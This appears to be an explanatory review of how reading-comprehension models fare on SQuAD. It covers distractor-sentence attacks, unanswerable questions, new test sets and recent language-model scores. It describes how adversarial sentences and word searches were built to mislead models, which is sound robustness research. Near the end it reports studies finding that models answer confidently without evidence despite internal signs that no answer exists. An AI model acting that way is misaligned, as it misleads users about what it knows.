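The 44 correct answers are weak evidence that the model relied on this heuristic. Right answers usually are of the right type and close to the question's words, so a careful reader would have given the same ones. The errors are stronger evidence, since a careful reader would not have answered "Tibetan". But there were only 55 errors, the researchers judged the causes themselves, and the model's design started from the heuristic. The researchers also believed that other models mostly learned the same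 heuristic, but they inferred this from similar scores, which models can reach in different ways. Rondeau and Hazen's later study of three other designs partly supported this idea.

### Sentences written to mislead

In mid-2017 Jia and Liang found a more direct test. If a model looks for the right type of answer near the question's words, then a new sentence that contains both should attract it, even if the sentence is about something else. They made such distractor sentences in four steps:

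1. **Change the question.** Software replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. **Invent an answer.** The software looks up the type of the real answer in a list of 26 types, each with a fixed fake answer. Here it is "Central Park".
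3. **Make a statement.** About 50 grammar rules turn the two into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Clean it up.** Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three more throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the real answer.

Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of a paragraph without changing the question or its correct answer. One question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and BiDAF's ensemble correctly answered John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the ensemble answered Jeff Dean.

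The test has two main versions. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random. AddSent tries up to five of them on each model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Jia and Liang ran both on 1,000 development questions, with 16 published models and with crowdworkers:

| F1 | Original paragraph | One random sentence | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
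| Average of the 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| BiDAF ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |

A higher score on the original paragraphs did not guarantee a higher score in the last column. The BiDAF ensemble was almost 11 points ahead of the Dynamic Chunk Reader on the original paragraphs but 3.6 points behind it in the last column. The Mnemonic Reader scored highest in that column, and Jia and Liang suspected that its self-attention helped it gather all the evidence for the right answer.

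The last column is unfair to people. Each altered paragraph went to a different group of three workers, and AddSent kept the worst result, so a careless mistake by any group counted against them. Suppose a group gets a question wrong 7.4% of the time for reasons unrelated to the added sentence, roughly what the original score implies. If the groups' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five groups slips is

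1 − 0.926⁵ ≈ 0.32

The actual loss was smaller, at 20.5 points. Not every question had five approved sentences, and some questions are hard for everybody, so mistakes come in clusters. Still, ordinary carelessness could account for all of the extra loss. A trained model always gives the same answer to the same paragraph, so it doesn't make careless mistakes of this kind. The middle column is therefore the better comparison. There, the models lost about 29 points on average and people lost 3.4.

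Models and people also made different kinds of mistakes. Jia and Liang looked at questions that were answered correctly on the original paragraph but wrongly on AddSent. The four models they studied most closely took the wrong answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of these cases, and people did so in 27.3%. They also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures to check that the added sentences didn't answer the questions. Only one could be read as an answer, because the software had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

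The models were more likely to answer correctly despite the distractor when the question repeated a phrase from the paragraph. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still got right, 41.5% shared four words in a row with the original text, compared with 21.0% of those it then got wrong. The ensemble also did better on short questions. Changing one word of a five-word question leaves less overlap with the distractor than changing one word of a long question. Both patterns are to be expected from models that match words.

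Another version, AddAny, adds ten English words in any order. A search program swaps words in and out, checking the model's probabilities each time, until the model answers incorrectly. The four main models' average F1 fell to 6.7. This was the largest drop, but it is weaker evidence about reading because the added words mostly worked only against the model they were chosen for. Ten words chosen against a single BiDAF cut its score to 4.8, while a single Match-LSTM still scored 58.4 on the same paragraphs. AddSent's sentences transferred between models much better, which suggests that the models shared a weakness.

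### Could training fix it?

Jia and Liang tried training BiDAF to handle distractors. They generated a distractor sentence for each training question, without the human cleaning, and trained the model from scratch on the original and altered questions together. Its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary questions fell by less than a point.

A slightly modified attack used other fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean", and put the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. The retrained model scored 39.2 on it, compared with 34.3 for a model without the extra training. The retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid a few names.

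The experiment is strong evidence about what the models had learned, because people had no training on distractors either, and one irrelevant sentence barely affected them. A model that fails on these sentences may still be useful for reading encyclopedias, which don't contain sentences like them.

Later models did better against the attacks. Miller and colleagues tested their collection of leaderboard models, up to XLNet in 2019, and found that each extra point of F1 on SQuAD went with about 1.5 extra points on AddSent. At that rate, the 18-point gap between BiDAF and XLNet on SQuAD would correspond to about 27 points on AddSent. Individual scores varied more around this trend than around the trend for new ordinary questions, so a SQuAD score only roughly predicted how well a model would resist the attacks.

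Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, nearly closed the remaining gap between adversarial and ordinary scores with ELECTRA-base, a model of 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It scored 89.9 EM on AddSent and 90.7 on ordinary SQuAD questions. Training worked best when 20% of the examples were adversarial, so the model's success may not extend to attacks it has not trained on.

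### Questions with no answer

Every SQuAD 1.1 question has an answer in its paragraph, so a model can return the span that seems most related to the question without checking whether the text answers it. In 2018 Rajpurkar and colleagues called this a root cause of models' weakness to distractors, and in SQuAD 2.0 they added questions that the paragraph does not answer.

Crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that look answerable from the paragraph but are not. They were shown SQuAD's existing questions as inspiration, and for each new question they had to highlight a plausible wrong answer. One paragraph on conservation law mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales", and a worker asked for the treaty's name. The paragraph does not name the treaty, but it mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act a few words later. A model that relies on answer type and nearby words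 would pick that.

Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the new questions to see how the workers had made them unanswerable:

| How the question goes wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text does not say | 24% | The text says who linked a bacterium to the Black Death; the question asks who discovered it |
| A name, number or date differs | 21% | The text has a forecast from the third report; the question asks for the fourth |
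| An opposite | 20% | The text says an extinction let rainforests spread; the question asks which one made them decline |
| Something the text rules out | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers; the question asks what it gave away "unconditionally" |
| A negation | 9% | Pharmacies have started to outsource some work; the question asks what they have "never" outsourced |
| An impossible condition | 4% | Troops left a city and came back; the question asks when they left for good |
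| The question does have an answer | 7% | – |

A program gets full marks on an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 for leaving the answer blank and zero for any other response. Almost half of the test questions (4,332 of 8,862) are unanswerable, so a program that never answers scores 48.9. The three models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried estimated the probability that a question had no answer and left it blank when that probability passed a threshold. The best of them, a reader with ELMo, scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 but 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, which is closer to the score for never answering than to the human score of 89.5.

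When these models answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer that the worker had highlighted. Crowdworkers made this error far less often, but when they did, 46% of their answers also matched the highlighted one.

Unanswerable questions were harder for models when people wrote them carefully. Rajpurkar and colleagues also tested models on unanswerable questions produced by software, either with Jia and Liang's word-swapping rules or by taking questions from other paragraphs of the same article. The best model's F1 on the development set was 89.6 with the word-swapped questions mixed in and 83.0 with those from other paragraphs, but only 67.6 with the hand-written ones.

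Still, a BERT ensemble passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0 within ten months of the dataset's release, and the best entry on Stanford's leaderboard, from June 2021, has an F1 of 93.2. This human score is also harder to dismiss than the one for SQuAD 1.1 because it is based on a majority vote.

Models may have improved so quickly because they learned to check whether the text supports an answer, which was the purpose of the new questions. But the training set contains 43,498 unanswerable questions from the same pool of workers, so models may also have learned the workers' habits, such as changing a date or adding "never". BiDAF's retraining on distractors gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously, but leaderboard scores aren't enough to confirm it.

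### Fresh questions from Wikipedia

Distractors and unanswerable questions are designed to make a model fail. Miller and colleagues instead tested the models on new questions written in the normal way. They repeated Stanford's data collection, gathering about 38,000 questions on text from Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the length of the paragraphs to SQuAD's and ran every model exactly as its makers had submitted it.

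Their plan rests on splitting the change in a model's error into three parts. Write *L*_S for its error on the old test set and *L*_S′ for its error on a new one. Write *L*_D and *L*_D′ for the errors it would have on endless supplies of questions of the old and new kinds. Then

*L*_S − *L*_S′ = (*L*_S − *L*_D) + (*L*_D − *L*_D′) + (*L*_D′ − *L*_S′)

A drop in score on a new test set can come from overfitting to the old one, from a different kind of text, or, to a small degree, from luck in the new sample. New questions from Wikipedia keep the kind of text the same, so a change of text contributes almost nothing and any large drop must come from overfitting.

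Models lost only 1.5 points on average, and their order hardly changed. Scores on the development set, whose answers had been public all along, also closely matched the hidden test scores for all but three entries. The makers of those three had trained their models on the development questions.

The new Wikipedia questions were probably a little harder or noisier, which lowered high scores more. Plain BiDAF lost only 0.7 points on them, while XLNet, the top model, lost 2.7. The trained researchers on Miller's team also lost 2.7, going from 95.1 to 92.4, and they had no leaderboard to adapt to, so XLNet's larger drop is not necessarily a sign of mild overfitting.

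### Other kinds of text

The other three sets changed only the source of the text. Models lost 3.8 points of F1 on average on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Their exact match scores fell further, by 20.0 points on Reddit and 24.8 on Amazon. The researchers lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points of F1 on the same three sets.

| F1 | SQuAD 1.1 | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
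| Trained researchers | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet-123, 2019 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| XLNet, 2019 | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT (large) | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

The researchers scored almost as well on Amazon product reviews (92.1) as on new Wikipedia paragraphs (92.4). BiDAF with ELMo, one of the strongest single models of 2017, scored almost 15 points lower on the reviews than on the Wikipedia paragraphs. It trailed the researchers by 9 points on SQuAD and by 23 on the reviews.

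Progress on SQuAD was real in the sense that models with higher scores also did better on questions they had never seen, including questions about other kinds of text. Each point gained on SQuAD went with about 1.4 points on Amazon reviews. From BiDAF to XLNet-123, F1 rose by 17.7 points on SQuAD and by 29.5 on Amazon. But the progress carried over unevenly. By 2019 the best models had caught up with the researchers on Wikipedia text, old and new, but were still at least 6 points behind on product reviews. Anyone who took the SQuAD score as a measure of reading in general would have overestimated how well the models did on Reddit or Amazon.

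A high score could also hide a problem specific to one system. XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of EM on *New York Times* articles, while the closely related XLNet-123 did not. Miller and colleagues suspected unusual punctuation characters, but replacing them did not help.

### What made the other text harder?

Miller and colleagues tested several explanations for the drops, but none accounted for them. One was that the new sets contained more of the question types on which models score lower. To test this, they averaged a model's SQuAD scores on each type, weighted by how common the type was in the new set. Suppose a model scores 100 on noun phrases and 75 on places. If SQuAD has equal numbers of each, the model's average is 87.5. If the new set has 30% noun phrases and 70% places, the prediction for the new set is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 75 = 82.5.

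Scores fell 14.0 points on Reddit, but the mix of answer types predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, and differences in grammar between each question and its answer sentence predicted 1.9. The kind of reasoning the questions needed predicted almost no loss, even though 20% of Reddit questions and 19% of Amazon questions required outside knowledge to connect two different wordings, compared with 8% on SQuAD. Paragraph length did not explain the drops either. Removing faulty Amazon questions by hand changed the average score by less than 0.1 points.

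The researchers did find that models' scores fell less on questions where all the crowdworkers gave the same answer, so part of the difficulty lies in questions that allow more than one response. But the researchers answered the same questions themselves, and their own scores hardly fell. Another obvious possible explanation is the style and vocabulary of informal writing, but these comparisons did not isolate its effect.

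More varied training helped some models. In a 2019 competition, teams trained systems on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best system, Delphi, did better on Reddit and Amazon text than any model trained on SQuAD alone. Many others did no better than their SQuAD scores predicted, and all of them scored well below the researchers.

### Current language models

These scores are now out of date. Current language models can answer SQuAD questions without special training on them. The most recent results are for SQuAD 2.0, and nobody seems to have published comparable scores for the largest current models on the distractor sentences or on Miller's test sets.

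Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, gave 10,000 of the public development questions to two leading commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both now superseded), and to several models with downloadable weights. The instructions were to answer only from the passage or to return an empty answer. They also fine-tuned the downloadable models, which means they trained them further, on 87,000 SQuAD questions. The scores below are exact match, with the two kinds of question shown separately:

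| Model | Answerable | Unanswerable | Overall EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 91.5 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6 | 88.7 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8 | 48.9 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 93.8 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.7 | 71.1 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 93.9 | 94.6 | 94.2 |

People scored 86.3 EM on the full development set in 2018, about the same as the two commercial models. In an early test cited by Sekharan and colleagues, ChatGPT scored only 18.1 EM on SQuAD 2.0, largely because it answered questions that have no answer. The development set has been on the web since 2018, so any of these models may have been trained on some of its questions.

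The fine-tuned rows are the clearest case of a higher score without better reading. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, gained 34 points after one pass through the SQuAD training questions and beat both Claude and Gemini by at least 4. Hardly anyone would conclude that it understands text better than those two models do. It learned what a SQuAD answer looks like, including where to cut a phrase and when to leave a blank, and the exact match metric rewards this.

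Sekharan and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to judge the answers that had failed. When given the passage and the question but not the reference answers, it accepted about 95% of the two commercial models' failed answers to answerable questions. When given only the reference answers and told to decide whether the meaning was the same, it accepted about 36% of Claude's and 41% of Gemini's.

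The judge also accepted over 90% of the answers that Claude and Gemini gave to "unanswerable" questions. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since the questions come with plausible wrong answers that had misled both models and people. But Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated in 2018 that 7% of the "unanswerable" questions do have an answer, which would be about 350 of the 5,010 in this test. The judge accepted 385 of Claude's answers and 517 of Gemini's. The 2018 estimate comes from a sample of 100, so the true number could be between about 170 and 690. Many of the apparent errors could therefore be mistakes in the dataset, but people would have to check the answers to know.

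A good score on SQuAD 2.0, where the instructions explicitly allow a blank answer, also does not mean that a model will admit it lacks information elsewhere. *Load-Bearing Context* (August 2026) concludes from several benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0, that modern language models often answer confidently without enough evidence. *AbstentionBench* (2025) and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) both report that models that reason at length before answering seem to be worse at admitting they lack information. The second paper also found that these models often carry internal signs that a problem has no solution but answer anyway.
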